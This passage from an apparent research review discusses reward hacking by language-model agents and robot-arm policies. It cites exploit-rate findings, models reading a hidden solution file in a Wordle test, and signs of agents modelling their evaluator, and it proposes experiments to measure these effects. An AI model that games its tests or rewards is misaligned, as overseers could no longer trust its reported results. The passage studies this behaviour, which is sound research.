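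Research on language-model agents supplies some of the missing measurements by counting how often agents exploit the tests that score them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports higher exploit rates for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning than for models aligned for public use, whose rates were close to zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, but does not infer a general effect of scale. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time among coding models. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, it found that the more capable ones exploited tests less, though the exploits may have moved to harder problems. In the environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an exploit rate of only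 8 percent, and visible exploitation appeared only in models that also showed measurable signs of modelling the evaluator. A foundation model that games its reward rarely fails the whole task, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), so its failures can be harder to see than a flipped brick. These findings suggest that the kind of training matters as well as capability, and that some language models represent how their work is scored. The manipulation cases can't establish either point on their own, because most involve single-task policies, with no comparable exploit rates across model sizes and no test of what the policy represents.

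### Experiments that would decide between the views

The most useful experiment would be to train policies of several sizes on a fixed set of flawed manipulation rewards and count how many runs end in an exploit. The set should include rewards that make the exploit the best policy, as in the lifting task with the badly placed reference point, and rewards that make it only a partial success, as in the stacking task.

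If larger policies exploit the first kind of reward more and the second kind less, a designer can predict the effect of capability by comparing returns. If they exploit both kinds more, that would support Dharna and colleagues' claim much better than any anecdote. If size makes little difference, the designer's mistake probably matters more than the strength of the learner.

The experiment should also vary how hard the exploit is to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) did this with language models playing Wordle on a computer that held a file with the solution. At the easiest of six levels the file was in plain view, and at the hardest it was encrypted and hidden among many folders. Each of five models played 30 times at each level. The models used the file less often as it became harder to find, and two of them used it every time at the easiest level but never at any other. In Reacher,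 researchers could shrink the region or require a stay longer than 15 steps, then check whether better learners still find the bonus when weaker ones no longer do.

Five runs per condition would be too few. If the true exploit rates are 10 and 30 percent, the standard error of the difference would be about 24 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. With 30 runs per condition, the standard error would be 10 points, so the difference would only just be detectable.

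*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of exploit rates state the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. For the robot arms, researchers could close each loophole, retrain, and count the repairs needed before the arm does the task. If one repair is usually enough, treating exploits as simulation bugs works in practice, but if new exploits keep appearing, designers need to plan for them. Repeating part of the experiment on physical arms would show how many of the exploits depend on the simulator.

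Finding out whether a policy represents its observer would be harder. Researchers could move the camera between episodes and include its position in the policy's observations. If the hand kept hovering in the same place, the policy would have learned only a position. Even if the hand followed the camera, the policy might have learned only a geometric rule, so researchers would also need to examine the network's internal representations.
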